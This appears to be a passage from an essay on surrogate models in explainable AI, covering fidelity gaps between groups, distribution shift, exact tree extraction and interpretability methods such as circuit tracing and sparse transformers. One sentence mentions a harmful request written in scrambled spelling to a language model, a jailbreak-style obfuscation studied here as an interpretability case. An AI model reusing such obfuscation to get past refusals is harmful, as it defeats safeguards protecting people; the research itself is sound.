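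Sullivan applies Nguyen's idea that a model needs a key, and suggests that people will probably need two steps to interpret an opaque network. First, an explanation method, which is itself an idealized model, translates the network's weights into features that people recognise, such as differences in pigmentation. Then a second key turns a fact about these features into a cautious claim about the world, for instance that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma.

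For the pneumonia network, a surrogate could supply the first step, that the network predicts a lower risk for asthmatic patients. The second key should turn this into the claim that asthmatic patients died less often under the care they received. Someone who concludes from the surrogate that asthma protects people has used the wrong key. The idea of a key describes this mistake well, but doctors had to supply the right one.

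Sullivan admits that researchers may not know the right key for a particular model, and that opacity might then become a problem. This brings her closer to Räz and Beisbart. She also says that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, because their link uncertainty is high.

She suggests judging these models by whether their idealizations fail, though she leaves a full account of failure for later work. The pneumonia case suggests that whether an idealization fails depends on the question the model is used to answer. Leaving out the care patients received is acceptable when an insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but not when a hospital is deciding whom to admit.

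### Advice for applicants and patients

Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues have shown that people who seek recourse by changing one of the features a surrogate uses may not get the result they expect, because features depend causally on one another, as with the applicant who changed employers to earn more. García Carrillo similarly points out that varying one input while holding the rest fixed assumes that the inputs are causally independent.

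For example, suppose that a hospital's model gives patients two points for smoking and one point for each unit of body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) above 25. It rates patients with six or more points as high risk. A surrogate that reproduces this rule exactly would still give bad advice to a smoker with a BMI of 29 who will gain weight if she quits:

| Situation | Smoking | BMI | Points | Rating |
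|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | yes | 29 | 6 | high |
| Only the smoking entry changes | no | 29 | 4 | low |
| She quits and gains weight | no | 31 | 6 | high |

The connections between features can also work in someone's favour. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income and savings add up to at least €60,000. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and savings of €10,000 seems to need a €10,000 raise. But if she will save a quarter of any raise by the time she reapplies, €8,000 is enough.

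Good advice therefore requires knowledge of how the features affect one another. A developer can't get this knowledge from the surrogate or from running the target model on more inputs. The hospital's model can calculate the points for any combination of smoking and BMI, but it contains no information about whether people who quit smoking gain weight.

The applicant wants a loan, and the lender's model decides who gets one. But the smoker wants to stay healthy, and her rating only indicates her health. Quitting may do her a lot of good even if the rating stays high, and other changes might lower the rating without making her healthier.

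This matters for Páez's claim that patients can act on the diabetes tree. Some diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, lower the tree's rating for some patients, so a patient who followed the tree literally might try to catch such an infection. If the forest treats her as the tree does, this would lower her rating but not her risk of diabetes. The physician whom Bastani and colleagues interviewed suspected that such diagnoses are really signs of a recent visit to a doctor. If so, the sensible advice is to see a doctor, which isn't one of the tree's conditions.

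A patient who follows the better-sounding advice to lower her cholesterol may do so with a drug, which adds a prescription to her record. The forest's features include prescriptions as well as diagnoses, so its prediction may be different for patients with that prescription. She couldn't learn this from a tree that includes the cholesterol diagnosis but not the prescription.

The same problem affects the question of whether quitting smoking would lower the forest's ratings. To check the tree's answer, Bastani and colleagues calculated how the forest's ratings would change if the smoking entry were set to "no" for everyone in a group. This is a good test of whether the tree describes the forest accurately, but it doesn't establish how the forest would rate patients after they had really quit, or whether fewer of them would develop diabetes. Doctors' good reasons for advising people to stop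 smoking come from medical research, not from the forest.

Páez allows for this, because he requires people to use everyday or expert knowledge to connect a model's features with the real setting. Few patients know enough medicine to tell which conditions in the tree cause diabetes and which are only signs of something else. They could act sensibly on the tree with a doctor's help, but much of what they needed to know would then come from the doctor.

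## Where global surrogates fail

The surrogate that misled the smoker reproduced her hospital's model exactly, but few global surrogates do. For example, the rule "approve if income is high" agrees with the lender's model on 95% of applicants. All of its errors are on the 50 applicants with high incomes and high debts. The rule approves all 50 of these applicants, whom the lender's model refuses, so its fidelity in that group is 0%.

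### Averages and groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in real records on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They tested four explanation methods, some local and some global, and compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race. If $\varphi$ is the overall fidelity and $\varphi_j$ the fidelity for group $j$, their two measures are

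$$\text{largest gap} = \max_j\,(\varphi - \varphi_j) \qquad\quad \text{mean gap} = \text{average of } |\varphi_j - \varphi_k| \text{ over all pairs of groups}$$

Fidelity for a disadvantaged group was up to 21% below the average, while the mean gap between groups reached 7%. The mean gap can be small even when one group has much lower fidelity than the rest. Suppose a surrogate has 96% fidelity for four large groups and 76% for a very small fifth one. Only four of the ten pairs of groups include the small group, so the mean gap is 8 points, although that group's fidelity is almost 20 points below average.

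A surrogate with such gaps can also make its target look fairer than it is. Suppose the lender's applicants form two groups of 500, each with 250 high earners, and all 50 people with high incomes and high debts belong to group B. The lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The income rule approves 50% of both, so a regulator who looked only at the surrogate would see no difference between the groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's difference in approval rates deviates from the target's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. An error is $+1$ when the surrogate approves someone the target refuses, and $-1$ when it refuses someone the target approves.

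A surrogate can have equal fidelity in two groups and still get the gap between their approval rates wrong, because its errors can go in opposite directions. If it wrongly approves 5% of one group and wrongly refuses 5% of the other, its fidelity is 95% in each, but its gap in approval rates is off by ten percentage points.

Developers can give small groups more weight when they fit the surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues found that this kind of training reduced the gaps without eliminating them, and that the benefit depended on the data and the method.

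### A different population

The lender's applicants mostly have either high income and low debt or the reverse. Suppose the lender moves into a region where income and debt are unrelated, with 250 applicants in each of the four combinations. The income rule is now wrong about 250 people, so its fidelity is 75%. A rule that refuses everybody would do equally well, because the lender approves only 250 of the 1,000. The surrogate no longer usefully summarizes the lender's decisions, although neither model has changed.

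Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a linear surrogate on a shifted population, using a neural network trained on data about Californian homes. The training data covered only the middle 80% of the income distribution. Since the outputs are numbers rather than labels, Eshbaugh measured the match with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f(x)-M(x))^2}{\text{variance of } f(x)}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. It was about 0.65 in the middle of the distribution but only 0.289 for the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network behaves in a highly nonlinear way there. Some of the drop may have a duller cause, since $R^2$ also falls when the network's outputs vary less. An average squared error of 0.1 gives an $R^2$ of 0.8 if the variance is 0.5, and 0.5 if the variance is 0.2.

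For the 10% of homes with the highest incomes, the surrogate's fidelity to the network stayed at an $R^2$ of about 0.65. But the network's error was nearly 80% larger for these homes than for those in the middle of the income range, and the surrogate predicted the true values better than the network did. A stable fidelity score is therefore no evidence that the target model is still accurate in a new population.

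### Correlated features

The home-ownership rule has 95% fidelity only because home ownership matches high income perfectly in the original population. If income, debt and home ownership all became unrelated, its fidelity would fall to 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

Imperfect correlations can also mislead an auditor, especially in small samples. Suppose home ownership matches high income for 98% of applicants, and the mismatches are unrelated to debt. The home-ownership rule has a fidelity of 93.2%, compared with 95% for the income rule. An auditor who compares the two rules on 100 random applicants, and tosses a coin if they tie, will choose home ownership about one time in ten, but almost never with 1,000 applicants.

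*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports an experiment on artificial data in which every pair of features had the same correlation. The researchers built the explanations, then changed the correlation and measured fidelity again. MUSE, which summarizes a model in rules, lost the most fidelity, closely followed by LIME and SHAP. The paper's own method, ROPE, which is designed to withstand such shifts, lost less than 10%. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the target models had no real pattern to learn, and the losses might be different for a useful model.

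### Different samples, different trees

The lender's income and debt rules have equal fidelity (a small case of the Rashomon effect), so an auditor will report whichever happens to have fewer exceptions in her sample. Two auditors could therefore name different features as the basis of the lender's decisions, even though their rules agree on 90% of applicants.

In a larger tree, a chance difference near the top affects everything below it, because each condition determines which cases reach the next ones. This is one reason repeated extractions from the same diabetes forest gave such different trees.

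Deeper trees are usually less stable, because fewer cases decide each split. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) compares 20 trees for each of many software configuration datasets. Better settings, including a minimum of three cases per leaf and Gini impurity to choose splits, reduced the spread of prediction errors by 22% and led to better configurations. Each tree learned from only about 50 measured cases. A surrogate's developer can query the target far more often, but the diabetes trees show that this reduces the instability and doesn't eliminate it.

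She could also use several trees at once. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) approximated forests of 500 trees by averaging the predictions of up to ten trees, either picked from the forest or assembled from its splits. Using more trees generally improved both fidelity and the stability of the predictions.

A single tree picked from a forest can be quite misleading about which features matter. In one simulation, the outcome depends only on four of 100 features and noise. The forest chooses each split from ten features drawn at random, so about 65% of its trees cannot use any of those four in their first condition. Readers would often be wrong to assume that the first condition uses the most important feature. Ten trees would be too complex to serve as a toy surrogate, since a nurse would have to follow each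 one and average the results.

### The price of a small surrogate

How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the task. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example from a survey of 4,000 people, in which a single tree explained 28% of the variation in household income and a collection of 500 trees explained 55%. The single tree was trained on the survey answers, not on the larger model's predictions. Still, a surrogate that predicted income only as well as that tree could not closely match the 500-tree model.

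A surrogate can also score well on fidelity and miss what made the target model worth using. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, and a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, but the surrogate explained only 67%, less than the 78% explained by a linear model trained directly on the costs.

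### Trees that are never wrong

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents a program that finds the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a forest for every possible input. The name comes from an older method by Breiman and Shang, which only approximates the forest.

It starts by collecting all the thresholds in the forest. These divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's output is the same everywhere inside a box. The new tree only has to separate boxes with different outputs. If $D(R)$ is the smallest depth of a tree that is exact for a region $R$ made up of such boxes, then

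$$D(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f \text{ gives one output throughout } R \\ \min\limits_{\text{splits of } R}\big(1+\max(D(R_1),\,D(R_2))\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where a split divides $R$ into $R_1$ and $R_2$. The lender's model has four boxes. A split on income leaves a low-income half that needs no further conditions and a high-income half that needs one, so the depth is 2. A forest with eight features and nine thresholds on each has $10^8$ boxes. The program copes by storing results for regions it has already solved and skipping splits that cannot lead to a smaller tree.

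Vidal and colleagues applied it to forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten forests for each dataset, using the version of the program that minimizes leaves.

| What the forest predicts | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 6 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 37 | 11 |
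| Credit risk | 47 | 39 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 31 |
| Wheat varieties | 56 | 215 | 14 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 |

The pulsar trees are a counterexample to Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". On average, they have fewer leaves than the diabetes tree from Bastani and colleagues, which has 16. Each pulsar tree always gives the same output as its forest, so an astronomer could replace the forest with the tree.

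For breast cancer, the average exact tree has 890 leaves and the largest has 1,717, so nobody could memorize one. Rudin's claim is therefore much more plausible if restricted to toy surrogates of complicated models, many of which have to be wrong somewhere because the smallest exact tree is far too big.

Much of that size is due to inputs that hardly ever occur. An exact tree has to match the forest's output on every possible input, even one that describes a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues pruned every split that had no training cases on one side, which cut the breast cancer tree to 23 leaves. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but it isn't guaranteed to agree on other inputs. In the version of the experiment that minimized depth, pruning lowered accuracy on new breast cancer cases from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned trees must have disagreed with their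 forests on at least 0.7% of those cases. A small tree can sometimes match the forest almost perfectly on the present population, but it may fail when unusual cases become common.

### The cost of exactness

These forests were tiny compared with one that has 384 features, and the program's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. With nine features, the breast cancer trees took 23 minutes each on average. A faster version took about a second and was still exact, but its trees had 48% more leaves.

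Even checking a proposed surrogate can be very hard. Vidal and colleagues prove this by building a forest from a logic problem that asks whether $k$ conditions can all be true together. Each of $k$ trees answers "yes" if its own condition holds, and another $k-1$ trees always answer "no", so the majority is "yes" only if all $k$ conditions hold. Verifying the simplest possible surrogate, "always no", therefore means finding out whether any input satisfies every condition, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

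*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines five kinds of question that people ask about a model's outputs. For a fixed number of trees, a program can answer four of them in polynomial time, though the exponent may grow with the number of trees. The fifth is to find the smallest set of features whose values guarantee an output, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Removing redundant conditions from an explanation is much easier, but the result may not be the smallest one. Even an exact surrogate would therefore not make every question about the forest easy to answer.

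*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) is more encouraging about the computation required. It translates forests into decision graphs and reports that the method scales very well with the number of trees. However, the graphs are meant for programs that compute reasons for individual decisions, not normally for people to read.

Another approach is to make a forest smaller without changing its outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that drops some trees and reweights the rest. The method builds a smaller forest, searches for an input on which it disagrees with the original, and adds that input as a constraint. It repeats this until no such input exists. Two methods from 2026 require the forests to agree only on inputs that resemble the data, and one of them further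 limits this to inputs on which the original forest is confident. These restrictions allow more compression, but the result is still a forest and may be too large to follow.

A developer can instead use a simple rule only where it works and the original model elsewhere, a combination the survey calls a hybrid model. The lender could apply "Refuse if income is low" to its 500 low-income applicants, for whom the rule is exactly right, and run its original model for everybody else. Half the applicants would then get a short, correct explanation, and the others would know that the rule doesn't cover them.

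### Pixels and word fragments

Adding nodes to a decision tree does not make it understandable if its conditions mean nothing to readers. A tree with 15 conditions can test at most 15 of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image. If the object moves one pixel to the left, every condition tests a different part of it.

*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) includes experiments with decision trees trained on images. The researchers marked the pixels that each tree tested to reach its output. These pixels were scattered over the whole image, whereas maps for image-recognition networks usually highlight particular regions. The trees learned from labelled images and were not surrogates, but a surrogate tree that tested pixels would have the same difficulty, even if it copied a network that responds to whole shapes.

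Language models process text as fragments of words, and these make equally poor conditions. A reader learns almost nothing from "the ninth fragment is 'ing'", and adding a word at the start of the sentence changes which fragment is ninth. A developer could instead give the tree recognisable features, such as whether a photograph contains snow. But someone would have to label the photographs, and the developer couldn't set "snow" to "no" and rerun the network, because the network takes only pixels.

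Researchers have built readable stand-ins for the insides of language models. These don't depend on such conditions, but they too are sensitive to the data they're applied to. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that they lose more faithfulness when the data shifts more.

### Checking a surrogate

A developer can test for most of these failures by running both models. The table applies three checks to rules for the lender.

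| Check | Approve if income is high | Approve if the applicant owns a home | Approve if income is high and debt is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the original applicants | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Lowest fidelity in any of the four income and debt groups | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fidelity if income, debt and home ownership are unrelated | 75% | 50% | 100% |

An evaluator should report fidelity for each group and count undue approvals and undue refusals separately. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same two gap measures as Balagopalan and colleagues. Small groups need more test cases than studies often have. Perhaps 20 of the test patients in the diabetes study had diabetes, and with that many patients, an observed fidelity of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 points. When records identify a group, such as smokers, a hospital can add every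 later patient in that group to the test.

Because nobody can list every group in advance, the developer can also fit a second small tree to predict where the surrogate and the target disagree. For the income rule, that tree would find the applicants with high incomes and high debts. She could then correct the surrogate or, if the correction would make it too large, warn people not to use it for that group.

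To check fidelity in other populations, she can run both models on records from another hospital or region, or reweight the records she has. It also helps to report the best constant rule's score for comparison. To catch features that the target ignores, she needs invented inputs in which correlated features vary independently. Some of these inputs will be unrealistic, so she should report the results separately from fidelity on real cases.

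An analyst should extract the surrogate several times from fresh samples and compare both the conditions and the outputs. Kronziel and colleagues measured output stability by running the models from 100 repetitions on the same 1,000 reference cases and comparing the predictions in pairs. If the outputs agree but the conditions differ, people should use the tree only to predict the target.

Comparing different surrogates can also help reveal their errors. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* recommends this for emulators of simulations, and uses disagreements between explanations to decide where to run the simulation again. The lender's income and debt rules disagree about 100 applicants, and those 100 include every error that either rule makes. But the income and home-ownership rules agree on all the real applicants, so comparing them on those applicants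 would not reveal any errors.

Random testing can't show that a surrogate matches the original model exactly. If the two agree on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a population, the developer can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of inputs from that population. To claim an exact match, she needs a proof or an exhaustive search for counterexamples, which may be feasible only for small models.

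A surrogate's conditions should be recognisable to the people who will use it, so whoever builds it should show them the conditions and ask what each one refers to. Fidelity scores don't measure this, so a decision tree that splits on pixels could pass every other check.

A dishonest developer can make a surrogate look faithful while using it to hide what matters, so an outside examiner should choose the groups and test inputs. Sullivan notes this risk for explanation methods generally.

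## Simplified models of the inside of neural networks

A surrogate can match its target's outputs perfectly without showing how the target produces them. Suppose a language model, a neural network that continues a piece of text, correctly adds any two numbers below 100. "Add the two numbers" is then an easily understood surrogate with 100% fidelity on those sums. But the network might have memorized all 10,000 answers, or it might carry digits as schoolchildren do or use some other method. These methods would probably fail in different ways on longer numbers, so someone who wants to predict the failures needs to know which one the network uses.

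Páez's account doesn't cover this question, because it deals only with inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, build simplified models of the steps in between. They also look inside because a language model's inputs are fragments of words, which make poor conditions for a decision tree, while the inside of the model may contain something closer to concepts that people recognise.

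Statisticians already work this way with simpler models. Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues point out in *Learning from learning machines* (2021) that statisticians' methods for understanding a fitted model all depend on direct access to the representation it has built, not just its predictions.

### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues presented a method for building such a surrogate. They applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

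Both are transformers, the usual type of language model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token with many neurons. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little about the network.

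Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a larger set of units to take the place of the MLP neurons. (They call the units features, but these are parts of the network, unlike the features in a patient's record.) Each unit reads information at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is what the units supply instead, training minimizes

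$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{penalty for active units})$$

The penalty serves a similar purpose to the size limit on a surrogate tree. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million units, but on average only 235 are active per token. Researchers label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it, and many units respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

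Substituting the units for the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose errors can build up from layer to layer when it runs by itself. The best replacement model for the 18-layer network had the same top choice for the next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. That rate would be very poor for a surrogate of the diabetes forest, which has only two labels, but a language model chooses among a great many tokens. The test was also hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

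To study a single prompt, they correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. At each layer they add an error term equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the units' output. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each token gets information from, and hold them fixed.

The exact match is not evidence that the units are right, because the error terms make up for whatever the units get wrong. Suppose an MLP adds 10 to some quantity and the units add 8, so the error term is 2. A much worse set of units that added only 3 would match just as well, with an error term of 7. Ameisen and colleagues say that the corrected model may not use the same mechanisms as the original. The corrected model is also a local explanation, since another prompt needs different error terms.

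The researchers then draw a graph of how the active units affect one another and the output on that prompt. If $a_s$ is the activity of unit $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $t$, the arrow from $s$ to $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of the values of its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the less important units, which typically cuts their number to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of units can still remain, so researchers group related ones by hand.

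*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorized an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. In the first, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to promote "Austin".

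A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by changing activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas units, activity in the Texas units fell, while the units for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, but it doesn't rule out the memorized association, which Lindsey and colleagues believe operates alongside it.

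Circuit tracing also partly answers the question about addition. For 36 + 59, some of Haiku's units respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promote answers ending in 5. Other units track the approximate size of the sum. Together, the two groups of units give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the units for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The description is useful but incomplete, and nobody could have worked it out from a list of Haiku's correct answers.

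### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they believe even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Some failures have known causes. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later has the word "Aunt" again, Haiku continues with "Sally". The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier but not that Haiku retrieved it because it had followed "Aunt". In another case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The replacement units probably fit such unusual text badly.

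The interventions are also a weaker check than they appear, because the researchers change a unit by fixing its effects up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that the unit's direct effects on other units before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final output, which are not guaranteed to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several units at once and used whichever layer gave the largest effect.

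In broader tests, they compared how strongly one unit influences another in the graph with the effect of switching the first unit off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Simplifying the graph can make it less faithful. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph with separate units for each layer showed a seven-step chain in which units for Copenhagen activated more units for Copenhagen. The newer units can write to many layers, so they collapse this chain into one step. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model works through the chain, the graph misdescribes its mechanism.

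Páez would probably not count these graphs as toy surrogates, because few lay people could use one. Even the experts mislabelled some of the addition units at first, confusing units for "6 plus 9" with units for any sum ending in 5. Most people could follow a hand-drawn summary of a few labelled boxes, but they would have to trust the researchers' labels and their choice of what to leave out. A user test would show whether people understand the summary, but it would not check whether the summary describes Haiku correctly.

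Circuit tracing adds to Páez's account another kind of agreement between a surrogate and its target. Páez denied that the two need any structural similarity. But a surrogate of internal steps is wrong if the target takes different steps, even when all their outputs agree, and researchers can test this by intervening on the target. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free program that produces these graphs for popular language models with public weights, so other researchers can now attempt such tests too.

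### Networks trained to be readable

Rudin advised using a readable model from the start, and researchers at OpenAI have tried something similar for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to follow.

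They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they held every other unit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, networks that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task.

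The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests that a long list could fool the network by lowering the average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but 0.01 among 200. If the threshold were 0.05, the network would correctly close the shorter nested list with two brackets but use only one for the longer list. Gao and colleagues found that the whole network does fail on long lists, and that dense networks of similar ability do too.

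This is a good example of the understanding Páez wants, because people used a simple description to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. But the three circuits were favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose them for looking simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time interpreting each by hand.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the level of the best models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that larger sparse networks offer a better balance of ability and readability, but that it remains hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in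 sparse networks one at a time, which is not true of dense networks.

A sparse network trained only on code is not a surrogate for a dense network, just as a small tree trained on patients' diagnoses is not a surrogate for the diabetes forest. To make a surrogate, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network together with "bridges", which translate activity at each layer between the sparse network and an existing dense one. When they changed the part of the sparse network that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used networks with only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

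### Toy networks as models of a class

Some researchers study tiny networks to learn about neural networks in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, uses this approach to examine why neurons respond to unrelated things. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to illustrate this. Suppose that they represent three concepts as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

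$$v_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87) \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The activity of the neurons is the sum of the vectors $v_i$ for the concepts that are present. To read out concept $i$, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching entry of $v_i$, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out for concepts 1, 2 and 3 |
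|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one concept is present but fails when all three are, so it suits concepts that rarely occur together. Neuron 1 changes with every concept, so no single label would make sense for it. Circuit tracing therefore replaces neurons with a larger number of units.

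Like the Ising model, a toy network of this kind is meant to represent a class of systems rather than a particular one. Physicists have a theory of phase transitions that explains why one simple model fits very different materials, but researchers have no comparable theory to show that a network with two neurons and one with billions of weights solve a problem in the same way.

Gao and colleagues suggest a different justification for this step. They find it plausible that transformers of all sizes, sparse and dense, learn some of the same circuit patterns. If so, researchers can study a small network to learn what to look for in a large one. The mistake with long lists, which sparse and dense networks share, supports this a little, as does Gao and colleagues' finding that mostly the same tokens are hard to predict for both kinds of network. But the networks compared were small, and the similarities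 are in their outputs, which can match for different reasons.

Small networks trained on the same task can learn qualitatively different methods. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which this happened with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A toy network may therefore not share a large network's mechanism. It can show how the large one might work, but researchers still have to intervene in the large one to check whether it works that way.

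### Simplifications that fail on new data

Friedman and colleagues found in experiments that a simplified model of a network's internal steps can fail outside the data used to build it. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. To choose a closing bracket, the network's attention has to find that opening bracket, which it does by comparing lists of numbers attached to the tokens.

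They simplified these lists in two common ways, either keeping only the few directions in which the numbers vary most or sorting the lists into clusters. They then put the simplified lists back into the network and compared its predictions with the original's. With as few as four directions, the two agreed almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so someone who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

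Another simplification had the opposite fault, making the network look more accurate than it was. Networks trained on brackets usually give almost all their attention to one token, so Friedman and colleagues forced all of it onto the token with the highest score. This version was faithful to the original on new arrangements at familiar depths. On deeper nesting, however, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was about 75% accurate. The original sometimes failed because it gave too much attention to other tokens, and the simplified version hid this weakness.

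They found a similar problem with larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the network had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference to the match.

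A likely explanation is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in familiar data. In the bracket task, this included whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find the right bracket in easy cases. The original network also used finer distinctions for harder cases. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still drop a distinction that the network represents only weakly.

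Surrogates that imitate a system's outputs also lose fidelity in new populations, and modeling the inside of a network doesn't remove this risk. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even if their replacement units had no error on the training data, they could behave very differently from the original network on other data. They hope that varied training data and matching every layer make this less likely, but they can't guarantee it.

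### When several surrogates fit

Even on familiar data, more than one account of a network's internal steps may fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which scores surrogates by their errors on chosen causal questions, gives a precise definition of when this happens. For a network, the questions can include "what would the output be if we forced this unit to 1?" The average error of a surrogate $e$ is

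$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $\mu$ determines which questions count and how much, and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers also have to specify which surrogates they allow. The problem is identifiable if exactly one allowed surrogate has the lowest average error, ignoring differences that everyone agrees don't matter. The best surrogate need not be good, so researchers should report its error too.

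The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input (0 or 1) to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the units and fixes the others at 0.

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
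| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

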